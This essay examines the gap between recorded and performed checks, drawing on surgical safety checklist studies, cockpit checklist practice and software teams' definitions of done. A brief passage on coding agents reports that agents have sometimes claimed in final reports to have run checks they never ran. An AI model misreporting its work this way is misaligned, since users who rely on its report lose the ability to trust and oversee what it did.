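# Checklist Compliance and Substantive Checking in Surgery, Aviation, Software and AI Agents

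## Required checks in surgery, aviation and software

A required check is a question that, by rule, someone must answer about the state of a piece of work before the work proceeds. Before a surgeon makes the first cut, a nurse asks whether the patient has had antibiotics. Before an airliner takes off, one pilot asks the other about the flaps, the panels that extend from the back of the wings for extra lift at low speed. Before a software team counts a feature as finished, a developer must confirm that its tests pass.

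A sign-off is a statement that the required checks are complete and the work may go ahead. It can be a spoken sentence, a signature, or a card that a developer drags into a column headed "done". Managers and investigators usually have to rely on sign-offs and ticked boxes afterwards, but researchers who watched the work itself have found that people often did less than these records indicate.

### The WHO Surgical Safety Checklist

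The World Health Organization published its one-page Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008, as part of a programme to reduce unsafe anaesthesia, avoidable infection and poor communication in operating rooms. In the accompanying manual, WHO (2008) described the list as a tool for clinicians and expressly not a regulatory device, and encouraged hospitals to add their own items. The list's questions become required checks once a hospital adopts the list as standard practice.

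One person, the checklist coordinator, leads the team through the list in three pauses. The coordinator is often the circulating nurse, who works outside the sterile area around the patient. At each pause, the coordinator should hold the operation until the team has dealt with every item for that pause.

At the sign-in, before the anaesthetic, the coordinator asks the patient to confirm their identity, the operation, its site on the body and their consent. The coordinator then checks that the surgeon has marked the site on the skin and that the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, is working. Finally, the coordinator asks the anaesthetist whether the anaesthesia safety check is complete, whether the patient has an allergy or a difficult airway, and whether the patient might lose more than half a litre of blood. WHO wants the coordinator to ask about allergies even when he or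 she already knows the answer, to find out whether the anaesthetist knows it. The surgeon's presence is desirable but not essential.

The time-out comes immediately before the first incision, and everyone in the room takes part. Team members introduce themselves by name and role. The surgeon, the anaesthetist and the nurse each confirm the patient, site and procedure aloud. The surgeon then describes the critical steps, likely duration and expected blood loss, the anaesthetist raises any concerns specific to the patient, and the nursing staff report on sterility and equipment. The coordinator also asks about antibiotics and whether the necessary scans are on display.

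The sign-out takes place before the patient leaves the room. The nurse confirms aloud the name of the procedure, the counts of instruments, sponges and needles, and the label on any tissue specimen. The team identifies any equipment that needs attention, and the surgeon, anaesthetist and nurse then discuss the patient's recovery. *Compliance and quality in administration of a surgical safety checklist* (Vogts, Hannam and colleagues, 2011) reports that staff at Auckland City Hospital carried out the sign-out in only 2 of the 100 operations observed. It suggests as one reason that the sign-out, unlike the check before the first incision, has no definite event to mark when it should happen.

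The items on a surgical checklist serve two purposes. Some verify a fact, such as whether the sponge count matches. Others are meant to make people talk. When the surgeon tells the room what could go wrong, there is no correct answer to compare it with. Any benefit comes from what the anaesthetist and nurses now know and from their having already spoken once. A nurse who silently and accurately ticked every box would achieve only the first purpose.

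WHO seems to have become more concerned about this within a year. The 2008 manual made the coordinator responsible for "checking the boxes on the list". In the revised manual, WHO (2009) changed the phrase to "performing the safety checks on the list" and warned that the checklist would probably be much less effective as a purely written instrument.

### The normal cockpit checklist

Pilots use "normal" checklists for ordinary flight, with a separate list for each phase, such as engine start, taxi, take-off and landing. Abnormal and emergency checklists are for malfunctions. United States regulations require airlines to have an approved procedure that covers the items necessary for safety and is designed so that no crew member has to rely on memory for what to check.

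Much of what outsiders know about how flight crews use checklists comes from *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (Degani and Wiener, 1990), a study for NASA. Degani and Wiener rode in the cockpit on 72 flights, interviewed pilots from seven airlines and read accident and incident reports. The checklist they found was a printed card, similar in concept to that of a 1943 bomber. Airlines disagreed about what belonged on it, partly because they differed over how far to trust the aircraft's computers to warn of a wrong setting. Of two airlines flying the Boeing 757, one had its pilots check 50 items between engine start and take-off, and the other 13.

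Pilots use the checklist card in two main ways. With a do-list, one pilot reads an item, the other sets the switch and announces its new position, and they move to the next item. With challenge and response, the pilots first set up the aircraft from memory, usually in a practised sweep across the panels, and then take out the card. One pilot reads an item aloud (the challenge), both look at the control or indicator, and the second pilot states what it shows (the response).

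The order matters because challenge and response gives the crew two chances to get each item right. They set it from memory, and then two people check it against the card. Degani and Wiener call these protections set-up redundancy and mutual redundancy in *Cockpit Checklists*, a later journal version of the study. A do-list lacks set-up redundancy, so if an interruption makes the reader skip a line, nobody has already set that switch and no later pass will catch the omission. Challenge and response was the most common method in commercial flying when they wrote. In OGHFA's aviation briefing note *Normal Checklists and Crew Coordination*, pilots likewise use normal checklists to verify actions they have already completed from memory.

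Pilots do not use the names consistently, which can confuse readers who compare sources. The trade magazine BCA (2018) uses "challenge/response" to mean reading each item and then doing it, almost the reverse of Degani and Wiener's usage. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls that method "challenge-do-verify", and calls setting everything first and checking afterwards "do-verify". According to PRISM's *Cockpit Checklist Fundementals* (2023), most operators use do-verify for normal checklists, while the FAA tells its inspectors not to accept it for emergencies unless the operator has substantial evidence that it works there. That seems sensible, since a crew has far less practice at shutting down a burning engine than at preparing for take-off.

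A paper checklist card has no boxes to tick and no pointer to the current line, so the only sign that the crew has reached the end is a spoken completion call, such as "before start checklist complete". This call is the cockpit's sign-off. Some airlines printed it as the last item on the list, others required it without printing it, and a few did not use it. Degani and Wiener often saw pilots omit the call or mumble it so faintly that the other pilot probably did not hear it.

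### The definition of done

A definition of done is a software team's agreed list of conditions that a piece of work must meet to count as finished. The list addresses a common ambiguity: a developer who calls a feature done may mean only that the programming is finished, while the person waiting for it assumes that someone has also tested it, documented it and made it ready to install. Agile Alliance, which promotes iterative methods of software development, traces the idea to a 2002 article in which Bill Wake pointed out how inconsistently teams used words like "done". Training materials for Scrum, a widely used framework for organising software teams, touched on the subject in 2003. By 2007, written checklists on team-room walls were widespread.

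Scrum teams work in short fixed periods called sprints, and each sprint should add something usable to the product, called an increment. Under the Scrum Guide, the framework's reference document, work counts as an increment only if it meets the definition of done. In the 2020 wording, which *Definition of Done* (2023) quotes at length, the definition is a formal description of the state of an increment that has reached the quality the product needs. Work that falls short goes back on the team's list of things to do. The team may not release it or present it at the review that ends the sprint, and normally may not count it towards its measured output.

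If the organisation has a standard definition of done, every team must follow it as a minimum. Otherwise the Scrum Team writes its own. The team includes the developers and the product owner, who decides what is worth building. (Before 2020 the developers alone wrote the definition.) The developers must conform to the definition, and *What is a Definition of Done?*, an explanation from the training organisation Scrum.org, describes it as their commitment. The people who do the work therefore usually also judge that it is finished. *Definition of Done* treats this as a principle, under which nobody needs to inspect an item further once a team member calls it done, and the product owner does not formally accept it. A developer who checks her own work against the team's list is therefore following procedure, whereas a pilot who answered his own challenges would be breaking it.

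Many teams add checks by other people. In code review, another developer reads a proposed change and comments on or approves it before it is merged into the shared code. In release approval, a designated person or group decides whether to release a finished version to users.

### Coding agents

Some of this work now falls to coding agents, AI systems that edit files and run commands over many steps to complete a software task. The software that runs the agent keeps a transcript, a log of each action and its result. When the agent stops, it writes a final report, typically a few paragraphs on what it changed and which checks it ran. Users often read only this report, because the transcript can run to hundreds of commands with their raw output, the interface may hide most of it, and reading it all would take much of the time they hoped to save by delegating. The final report therefore often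 serves as the sign-off, although agents have sometimes reported checks that they never ran.

### From the question to the mark

An item from each field shows how far the mark in the record can lie from the fact it stands for.

The surgical question is "Has antibiotic prophylaxis been given within the last 60 minutes?" The timing matters because the drug protects best when enough of it is in the patient's blood and tissue at incision. The coordinator asks the question aloud during the time-out, and the person responsible for the drug, usually the anaesthetist, answers. If the patient has not had the antibiotic, the team gives it then. If the dose was given more than an hour ago, the team considers giving another. The coordinator then marks either "yes" or "not applicable".

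The antibiotic item on the WHO checklist has no box for "no". In 2008 WHO told coordinators to leave the item blank if the dose had been given too long ago and the team decided against repeating it, but the 2009 manual omits this instruction. A blank can therefore mean either that the team discussed the antibiotic and made a decision or that nobody asked. A tick does not show when the antibiotic was injected, and WHO requires only verbal confirmation, so the anaesthetist may be reading from the chart or relying on memory. The coordinator can also read an item aloud and tick it when nobody has replied. In Auckland, Vogts and colleagues recorded that the person running the checklist stated whether the patient had an allergy in 95% of sign-ins, but that the anaesthetic team acknowledged this in only 23% of those cases.

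In the cockpit, the challenge is "flaps". The second pilot should look at the flap handle, the dial that shows the flaps' actual position and the light for the slats, which do a similar job on the front edge of the wing. Degani and Wiener recommend that the response be the value itself, because a pilot can say "checked" or "set" without looking at anything. One pilot reported doing this in a confidential incident report. He had answered "checked and set" with the previous landing's speeds still on the instruments, and noticed only during the take-off run.

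Requiring crew members to state the value helps, but it does not guarantee that they look at the instrument. Delta Air Lines Flight 1141 crashed after take-off from Dallas-Fort Worth in August 1988. The cockpit voice recorder captured the first officer's full and correct response to the flaps challenge, "fifteen, fifteen, green light". The flaps and slats were not extended, and Delta accepted responsibility for that reason, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Failed to Set Flaps in Texas Crash, Delta Says*. Investigators found that the response came less than a second after the challenge, which left little time to do or verify anything. Anyone who heard only that response would have concluded that the aircraft was ready to fly.

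A tick beside "tests pass" can be unreliable, although the item looks like the safest of the three because a machine produces the answer. A software test is a short program that runs part of the product on a known input and compares the result with the expected one. To check the item properly, a developer runs the full set of tests on the final version of the code and reads the output, which lists how many passed, failed or did not run. She then ticks the item on the team's list, but the tick does not depend on the output. It would look the same if she had run the tests in the morning and changed two lines after lunch, or had run only the tests for the part she was working on.

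A coding agent reports a check as done with a sentence in its final report, such as "all tests pass". If the agent did run the tests, the transcript contains the command and its output, along with any edits the agent made afterwards. A user who opens the transcript can therefore compare the claim with what the agent did, which a hospital auditor cannot do with only a ticked form. Even a complete test run on the final code may not cover everything the user has in mind, because a test can reveal only the kinds of fault its author thought to look for.

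## Recorded, performed and effective checks

A tick beside the antibiotic question on a surgical checklist is direct evidence only that somebody marked the item. Managers who read the form usually also infer that the team asked and answered the question, and that the team would have found out if the patient had not had the drug. Either inference can be wrong. Even a team that asks every question may ask in a way that would never reveal a missed dose.

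Recorded compliance is the share of required checks that staff have marked complete. Fidelity is how closely a check, as performed, matches what was intended. In an operating room, it depends on whether the coordinator read the item aloud, at the right pause, to people who listened and answered. A substantive check is one carried out in a way that would probably reveal the fault it is meant to find. High fidelity usually helps, but it does not make a check substantive if the checklist's designers misjudged what would reveal the fault.

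### The chance of an alarm

Two probabilities make "would probably reveal the fault" more exact. Sensitivity is the chance that the team raises an alarm when the fault is present, and the false-alarm rate is the chance that it raises one when the fault is absent. Sensitivity alone is not enough, because a team that stopped every operation to query the antibiotic would catch every missing dose, but its alarms would not show which patients lacked one.

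In a hypothetical hospital, two teams each perform 1,000 operations, and 20 of each team's patients reach the time-out without the antibiotic they need. On the first team, the anaesthetist looks at the drug chart before answering, and the team catches 18 of the 20. It also raises 10 false alarms, for patients who had received the drug although nobody had charted it. Its sensitivity is 90% (18 of 20), and its false-alarm rate is about 1% (10 of 980). On the second team, the coordinator reads the item quickly and ticks it when someone murmurs. That team catches 1 of the 20, a sensitivity of 5%, and raises no false alarms.

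Both teams have 100% recorded compliance. When a team notices a missing dose, the anaesthetist gives it and the coordinator ticks "yes", but the coordinator also ticks "yes" when the team doesn't notice.

However, the first team's tick is much better evidence that the patient has had the antibiotic. Before any check, 2% of patients lack it. Among operations where the team raises no alarm, the patient still lacks it in 2 of 972 (0.2%) with the first team and 19 of 999 (1.9%) with the second. The second team's sign-off therefore gives the surgeon almost no more reason for confidence than she had before the check.

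The example also suggests why a useless check can last for years. A coordinator who ticked the antibiotic box without asking anyone would be right 98% of the time. Most patients who missed the dose would not get an infection, and when one did, it would be hard to trace to that morning's tick. Counting catches is not enough to estimate a check's sensitivity, because a team that caught one missing dose may have faced one or twenty. Researchers also need an independent count of the faults, which they could get by planting known faults in a simulated operation. The surgical studies have mostly compared the record with what people said and did, which is easier.

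### The record and the operating room

In the closest comparison of recorded and performed checks, *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) scored video and sound recordings of 45 gynaecological operations in one Copenhagen operating room against what the circulating nurse had ticked in each patient's electronic record. On average, nurses had ticked 89% of the list's 28 items, while the recordings showed teams completing 47%. Nurses ticked the team introductions in 43 operations, but the researchers heard them in only 3. For the antibiotic item, the figures were 31 and 5. Nurses also recorded a sign-out in 42 operations although only 36 had one, so at least six records describe a sign-out that did not happen.

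False ticks explain only part of the gap. Møller and colleagues counted an item only if someone said it aloud at the right stage of the operation. Staff did check the pulse oximeter and the anaesthesia machine, but silently, so each of those items counted in only 1 of 45 operations. Staff also counted instruments and sponges aloud in every operation, but often so early that only 15 of the 36 sign-outs included a count. Conversely, staff verified the patient's identity aloud in all 45 operations, but the nurses ticked that item in only 39. Møller and colleagues did not establish whether the patients whose antibiotics nobody mentioned had received them, and they leave that question for later research.

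Brown, Bermingham and colleagues report the widest gap in *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!* (2021). At their hospital, an audit of patients' notes found 100% compliance, while direct observation found 3.5%. They replaced the paper form with a reusable laminated one, ran an education and marketing campaign across the professions, coached staff and adjusted the procedure in response to complaints and suggestions. Over five rounds of observation, compliance rose to 63%. The totals do not show how much each change contributed, and staff may have behaved better once they knew the checklist was under scrutiny. An audit of the notes could not have detected the improvement, because documented compliance was already 100%.

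Better records don't always show whether staff performed more checks. *Improving Compliance With the Surgical Safety Checklist* describes an audit at a teaching hospital in Sudan in July 2025. Reviewers read 50 sets of operative notes before the hospital trained staff and introduced standard documentation templates, and another 50 afterwards. The share of notes recording a pulse oximeter check rose from 18% to 100%. Staff may have started checking the oximeter, but they may also have checked it all along and only now had a place to record it, or have filled in the new template without checking.

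Several other groups have compared reported figures with direct evidence. Giles, Munn and colleagues (2017), in *Use of surgical safety checklists in Australian operating theatres*, sent trained observers into 11 hospitals and also audited medical records. Rennie, Soenens and colleagues (2026), in *Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR*, reviewed 212 operations inside blood vessels at one centre. Their figures come from a summary by the company that sells the video system and has an interest in the finding. Salgado, Barber and Danic (2019), in *Objective Assessment of Checklist Fidelity Using Digital Audio Recording*, used only audio recordings and compared the result with a compliance rate their hospital had reported earlier, so the two numbers do not cover the same operations.

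| Study | Reported | Observed | What the observed figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Møller and colleagues | 89% | 47% | Average share of items completed, all three pauses |
| Rennie and colleagues | 95.5% | 46.8% | Average share of time-out items completed |
| Giles and colleagues | 86% | 27% | Average share of checklist components completed |
| Salgado and colleagues | 97.6% | 73.6% | How often the recordings showed a precisely executed checklist |
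| Brown and colleagues | 100% | 3.5% | Compliance before the improvement project |

The gaps are all in the same direction, and the methods differ enough that a single flaw is unlikely to explain this. Their sizes are much less informative because the observed percentages measure different things.

*Implementing a surgical checklist* (Levy, Senter and Hawkins, 2012) found poor adherence to individual items at a specialist children's hospital. Staff at that hospital had documented the pre-incision part of the checklist as complete in 100% of cases, but had either skipped most of its items or not performed them as designed, according to *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015). Levy and colleagues blamed the way the hospital had introduced the checklist.

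### Attempted, complete and attended to

*Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (2013), by Pickering and colleagues, shows how much measured compliance depends on what observers check. They watched 294 operations in five UK hospitals. Teams attempted a time-out in 257 of them (87.4%), fairly close to the 95% that Biffl and colleagues cite from administrative audits of the same work. But teams communicated all the required information in only 141 of those time-outs (54.9%), or 48% of all operations. The whole team was present in 77.4% of time-outs, and the observers saw active participation in 72.8%. Teams attempted the sign-out in just 26 operations (8.8%).

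The five hospitals also differed widely. Teams attempted a time-out in 42% of operations at one hospital and in every operation at another. The share of time-outs in which teams communicated all the information ranged from 15% to 83%. Surgical specialty made no detectable difference to how often teams attempted the pauses, so Pickering and colleagues point to the culture of each organisation. With only five hospitals, they could show that something about the hospital mattered but could not identify what.

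Biffl and colleagues studied which checklist items teams leave out. More than 90% of the Colorado hospitals that answered a survey had said they used the checklist. In ten hospitals, trained staff members then watched 854 operations without telling the teams. Before the incision, teams verified the patient and the procedure in at least 95% of cases. They mentioned the anaesthetist's concerns in 39%, the expected blood loss in 19% and the expected duration in 16%, and introduced themselves in 30%. Giles and colleagues found a similar pattern in Australia, where teams confirmed the correct patient in 99% of observations but completed only about a quarter of the list overall.

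Teams thus seem to keep the items that verify facts it would be shocking to get wrong, and drop those meant to make people talk. This is somewhat reassuring about the risk of operating on the wrong patient, but much less so about an unexpected haemorrhage, for which the team needs to have heard the surgeon's estimate. The Colorado observers also judged that doctors took an active part in only 71% of cases. They noted that most of the team was not paying attention in 9% of cases, and that the team was "just going through the motions" in 4%.

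A stricter test is whether anyone responded. Cullati, Le Du and colleagues (2013), in *Is the Surgical Safety Checklist successfully conducted?*, observed 80 time-outs and 81 sign-outs during planned operations in Geneva in 2010. They distinguished items that one team member "confirmed" from items that at least one other member also "validated". Teams held nearly all the pauses, and one person confirmed each time-out item in 72% to 100% of cases. But a second person validated every item in only 13% of time-outs and 3% of sign-outs.

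The scoring rule partly explains such low numbers. Suppose a team handles each of 20 items properly 90% of the time, and its lapses are independent of one another. The team would score 90% if an observer reported the average share of items handled properly, but only about 12% if the observer counted only operations with all 20 items right. Patient Safety Solutions' *Vanderbilt's Electronic Procedural Timeout* describes a study by Singer and colleagues of more than 200 operations in South Carolina, in which teams completed the whole checklist only 3% of the time. The same caution applies to that figure. The Geneva result shows that complete mutual confirmation was rare, but the other 87% of time-outs may still have been useful.

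*Adherence to the WHO surgical safety checklist* (Schwendimann, Blatter and colleagues, 2019) found that teams at University Hospital Basel dealt with nearly every item in 96% to 100% of 72 time-outs. They carried out only 7 of 32 sign-outs correctly, mostly because the surgeon or nurses had left or the anaesthetist was busy elsewhere. Since the same hospital did so well on time-outs, it is hard to attribute the poor sign-outs simply to careless staff.

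### What an observer misses

People often behave better when they know someone is watching. The Basel teams acknowledged the observers in 21% of observations, so their near-perfect time-outs may be better than their usual ones. The secret observers in Colorado reduced this problem. In Copenhagen, staff had agreed to be recorded, but the system had been running for almost a year, long enough for them to stop thinking about it. If observation improves behaviour, the true gap between recorded and performed checks is wider than the studies report.

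Scoring rules can instead understate how many checks were performed, as with the silent oximeter checks in Copenhagen. An audio recorder cannot pick up an anaesthetist who nods or holds up an empty syringe. In Salgado's data, staff completed the item on labelling specimens in only 34% of the audited cases, but Patient Safety Solutions' *Another Way to Verify Checklist Compliance* (2017) notes that it is unclear how many of the operations produced a specimen. The figure was 80% for the antibiotic question, which applies to far more patients.

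Attention is even harder to observe, because someone can stand still and look at the surgeon while thinking about the next patient. Møller and colleagues counted people as focused if they had stopped other tasks and conversations, and on average 76% of those present met that standard. Checklist completion was not clearly higher overall in operations where more people were focused, and the association was statistically significant only at the sign-out. However, the study's 45 operations are too few to rule out a modest link.

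### Box-ticking and other failures

When the record and the work disagree, several different things may have happened, and they call for different remedies.

Box-ticking is marking a check complete without doing the part that would reveal a fault. In surgery, the checklist coordinator might read out "antibiotics", hear no reply, and tick the box. She may do this without meaning to deceive anyone, because she assumes the anaesthetist has given the drug, as he nearly always has, and sees the tick as paperwork for starting the operation. Reminding her to complete the form will not help, because she already completes it every time.

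An honest omission is a check that someone forgot or had no chance to do, and that nobody claims to have done. If a Basel surgeon left before the sign-out and the nurse kept its boxes blank, the record would be accurate and the hospital could count the failure. A reminder or a better-timed pause might fix it. Recorded compliance detects honest omissions well, but a manager who presses for a higher figure gives staff a reason to tick boxes for checks that nobody did.

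A record is falsified when someone marks a check as done knowing that it was not. Falsification differs from box-ticking in what the person believed, which an observer usually cannot see. The nurses who recorded the missing Copenhagen sign-outs as done may have known that none had taken place. They may instead have ticked the boxes early, expecting the surgeon to hold a sign-out, or thought that an earlier conversation counted. In *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*, an interview study, several health professionals said that staff marked the checklist review as complete even when it was not. The interviews confirm that this happens, but not how often staff thought of the record as false.

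A deviation from the procedure is justified if the team could defend its reason to someone who understood the check's purpose. Biffl and colleagues suggest that team introductions may be unnecessary for people who often work together, and that expected blood loss may seem irrelevant to a short, routine operation. They did not record the details of each operation, so some of their low percentages may partly reflect sensible omissions. But they also give the main reason for caution, which is that the list is supposed to make a habit of speaking up, and a team that skips the discussion whenever a case looks routine will also skip it when that appearance is wrong. If the team noted what it left out and why, others could at least judge the decision. If the coordinator ticks the item instead, nobody can distinguish the deviation from box-ticking.

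Finally, a careful check can still miss an error. Suppose a nurse charts an antibiotic dose at 8:40 but then has to deal with a blocked drip, and the drug never reaches the patient. The anaesthetist later reads the chart, finds the entry and says so. The team has done everything the checklist asks for, but reading the chart reveals a missed dose only if nobody charted it. More discipline would not catch this error, so the team would need another source of evidence, such as the drip itself.

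### Hard cases

Whether a nurse can reasonably tick an item she verified ten minutes ago without asking again depends on the item. If she read the patient's allergies on the chart, they will not have changed and her tick is accurate, but the item is also meant to test whether the anaesthetist knows about them, and ticking it silently doesn't test that. If she saw that the antibiotic had been given 55 minutes earlier, 65 minutes have now passed, and a "yes" to the 60-minute question is false. If she counted the sponges, the surgeon may have used another since, a concern Møller and colleagues raise about the early counts in Copenhagen.

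The nurse has to be sure that the person she checked is the person on the table, even though a patient's identity seems as stable as an allergy. An interviewee in *Study: Safety checklist reduces mortality*, a trade newsletter article, criticised hospitals for relying on a confirmation in the holding room, often by people who would not be caring for the patient during the operation. The interviewee said this allowed one more chance for error. The nurse in all these examples did a real check, so she was not box-ticking. But her earlier check can replace the required one only if nothing relevant could have changed in between and nobody else needed to hear the answer.

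In the reverse case, a coordinator saves time by ticking the whole form while the patient is still in the corridor, then leads a thorough time-out in which the anaesthetist discovers that he has not given the antibiotic. Every tick was premature and at least one was false when she made it, but the check worked and the patient got the drug. An auditor who inferred from the early ticks that this team did not check would be mistaken. The hospital still has good reason to discourage the habit, because the form would look the same if the team skipped the time-out on a busier day.

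A time-out that appears to go perfectly is the hardest for an observer to judge. Suppose everyone is present and silent, the coordinator reads each item, and the anaesthetist answers "antibiotics given at 8:40" without hesitation. Pickering and colleagues would have given this team full marks on all three of their measures. If the anaesthetist has just looked at the chart, his answer is good evidence that the antibiotics were given. If he is reciting what he does every morning at about that time, he would probably give the same answer on a day he forgot. On the 98% of days when he remembers, the answer is true and sounds the same whether or not he checked.

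## Whether poor use explains why some checklist programmes showed no benefit

In 2009, a study in eight hospitals linked the WHO checklist to a drop of nearly half in deaths after surgery. Five years later, a study of 101 hospitals in Ontario, where the provincial government had made a surgical checklist compulsory, found no clear benefit. Many supporters of the checklist attribute the disappointing results to poor use. They argue that the checklist reduces harm when teams use it as intended, but that teams often don't when it is compulsory, so the results don't show that it is useless.

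A hospital with poor results needs to know whether poor use explains them, because it could either coach its staff or spend the money on something else. The explanation is also easy to misuse, since someone who credits the checklist with every success and blames the staff for every failure could never discover that the checklist doesn't work. Even if a checklist saves lives in Manila and is used badly in Ontario, poor use may not explain the lack of benefit in Ontario, because the checklist might have helped little there even with perfect use.

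### Whether the checklist reduces harm

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, followed 3,733 patients before eight hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The hospitals ranged from large public ones in Seattle and London to a district hospital in Ifakara, Tanzania. The share of patients who died in hospital within 30 days of surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

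A before-and-after study like this can show that outcomes improved when the checklist arrived, but it cannot separate the checklist's effect from that of anything else that changed in the same months. Haynes and colleagues kept the study under a year to limit the effect of long-term trends, and found that the result did not depend on any single hospital or on whether a researcher was in the room. But they had no comparison hospitals without the checklist. The checklist also came with lectures, visits from the investigators and feedback on each hospital's weak points, and three hospitals changed where staff gave antibiotics.

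At one lower-income hospital, the share of patients who got antibiotics on time rose from 30% to 96% and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%, as one would expect if the checklist worked by preventing missed doses. At one high-income hospital, by contrast, staff already carried out all six tracked safety measures in 94% of operations. That figure did not change, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The new team briefings, which the researchers could not measure, may have caused this drop, but so may something unrelated to the checklist.

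In 2015, Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues reported a stronger test in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*. They ran a stepped-wedge trial, in which every group eventually gets the intervention but in random order. Five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals started using the checklist three to four weeks apart. Some specialties therefore had the checklist while others were still waiting, which helps separate its effect from a general improvement over the same weeks. The random order also prevented the most enthusiastic specialty from choosing to go first.

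Complications fell from 19.9% of 2,212 operations before the checklist to 11.5% of the 2,263 operations in which teams used all three parts of it. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could easily be due to chance. Almost all of the fall in deaths came from the smaller hospital.

The trial has two problems that are hard to fix together. The 11.5% complication rate excludes 820 operations in which teams used only part of the checklist, or none of it, after their specialty had adopted it. Including those operations raises the rate to 12.4%, still much lower than before the checklist. The mix of operations also changed. Orthopaedic operations, which had far fewer complications than heart and chest operations, made up 33% of operations before the checklist and 55% of those with full use. After adjusting for specialty, age, illness, urgency and time, Haugen and colleagues still found that the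 odds of a complication were almost twice as high without the checklist, but this analysis also excludes the 820 operations.

The trial also randomised only five groups, so chance differences between them could have greatly affected the results. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, criticises the trial for the imbalance between groups and for not establishing why teams skipped the checklist. The review also describes a trial in India by Chaudhary and colleagues that randomised 700 patients to surgery with or without the checklist. Deaths, bleeding and wound complications were less frequent with the checklist, but the total complication rate was not lower. The surgical teams knew which patients were assigned to the checklist, and may have carried some of its habits over to the other patients.

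There is therefore fair support for the premise that the checklist reduces complications, at least when it comes with training and attention. The evidence that it reduces deaths is weaker, and the size of the benefit is uncertain.

### The Ontario studies

*Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before each adopted a checklist with outcomes in three months afterwards. The hospitals performed 109,341 procedures in the first period and 106,370 in the second. After adjustment for differences between patients, the risk of death was 0.71% before and 0.65% after, and the risk of complications was 3.86% before and 3.82% after.

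The odds of dying were 9% lower after adoption (odds ratio 0.91, 95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03). About 71 of every 10,000 patients died before adoption, so the interval, which is roughly the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 14 fewer deaths per 10,000 to 2 more. Fourteen fewer deaths would easily justify a few minutes' conversation per operation, so the study does not show that the checklist is useless. But an effect as large as the eight-hospital study's, an odds ratio of about 0.53, would have meant about 33 fewer deaths per 10,000, which is far outside the interval.

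That comparison is a little unfair, because half of the eight hospitals were in low- or middle-income countries. At the four high-income hospitals, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, but this was based on only about 30 deaths and was not statistically significant, so it doesn't conflict with the Ontario result. The results for complications do conflict. Complications fell from 10.3% to 7.1% at the same four hospitals, while the odds ratio in Ontario was 0.97, with an interval from 0.90 to 1.03, which is consistent with a reduction of about 10% at most.

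O'Leary, Wijeysundera and Crawford (2016), in *Effect of surgical safety checklists on pediatric surgical complications in Ontario*, found the same pattern in children. They compared a full year before Ontario introduced public reporting of checklist use with a full year after, across 116 hospitals. The adjusted odds ratio for complications was 1.01 (confidence interval 0.90 to 1.14).

| Study | Design | Deaths, before and after | Complications, before and after |
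|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | Before-and-after, 8 hospitals | 1.5%, 0.8% | 11.0%, 7.0% |
| Haugen and colleagues | Stepped-wedge trial, 2 hospitals | 1.6%, 1.0% | 19.9%, 12.4% (all operations) |
| *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* | Before-and-after, 101 hospitals | 0.71%, 0.65% | 3.86%, 3.82% |
| O’Leary and colleagues | Before-and-after, 116 hospitals, children | One death in total | 4.08%, 4.12% |

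The complication rates cannot be compared between rows because the studies counted different events in different patients. In the eight-hospital study, full-time data collectors followed each patient, while the Ontario studies relied on administrative records. Incomplete records might partly explain the low Ontario rates. They are a less convincing explanation for the lack of change, because the Norwegian trial also relied on routine hospital codes and found a large fall in complications.

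### Leape's reply and Urbach's answer

In the first half of 2013, nearly all of 97 large community hospitals in Ontario reported checklist compliance of 99% or 100%, and the lowest figure was 91.6%. These figures came from the checklist coordinator in each operating room, who decided whether the team had completed the list.

Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, did not believe them. In an editorial published with the Ontario study, he argued that the checklist probably failed because it "was not actually used", according to The Hospitalist's *Surgical checklists failed to improve outcomes*. He considered gaming universal. He cited low observed compliance in Britain, with figures that match those of Pickering and colleagues, and a Dutch study in which teams fully complied in only 39% of operations. He also thought three months was too short for an effect to appear, and that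 Ontario had made the checklist compulsory too early.

Leape was probably right that the reported compliance figures were too high, since observers in several countries have found much lower compliance than the records showed. However, his evidence came from Britain and the Netherlands. No one had observed Ontario's operating rooms, so neither he nor his critics could know how badly teams there used the checklist.

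For poor use to explain the Ontario results, teams must have used the checklist properly in no more than about a third of operations. This assumes that proper use prevents 31% of complications, as the figures from the four high-income hospitals suggest, and that poor use prevents none. The Ontario data allow an overall reduction of about 10% at most, which is about a third of 31%. The same calculation for deaths, using the 47% reduction across all eight hospitals, gives a limit of about 43%.

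Figures that low are believable, but teams in the eight-hospital study also had many lapses. Even after they adopted the checklist, only 57% of their patients received all six of the tracked safety measures, yet outcomes improved. Poor use could explain the whole difference only if it was considerably worse in Ontario than in the hospitals that reported success.

Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues answered their critics later that year in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014). They noted that few people had considered that the checklist might be ineffective, and that critics attacked their methods even though the favourable studies had used the same ones. The second point is a good reply to anyone who accepts before-and-after studies only when they like the result, but it doesn't answer Leape's main objection, about how teams used the checklist.

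Their better argument is that the original effect was implausibly large. It was bigger than the combined effect of the checklist's individual parts, and earlier research suggested that even perfect care would prevent far fewer than half of surgical deaths. Many of the items were also already routine in Canada. Accreditation rules had long required hospitals to mark the surgical site and verify the patient's identity, and blood oxygen monitoring had been standard for decades. A checklist can't do much to increase something that nearly everyone already does, although it might still improve communication.

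Urbach and colleagues asked for randomised evidence and specifically mentioned stepped-wedge trials. The Norwegian trial was published a few months later and found a benefit from the checklist. Despite its flaws, the trial makes it harder to argue that the earlier benefits came entirely from weak study designs.

### Better outcomes when teams complete the checklist

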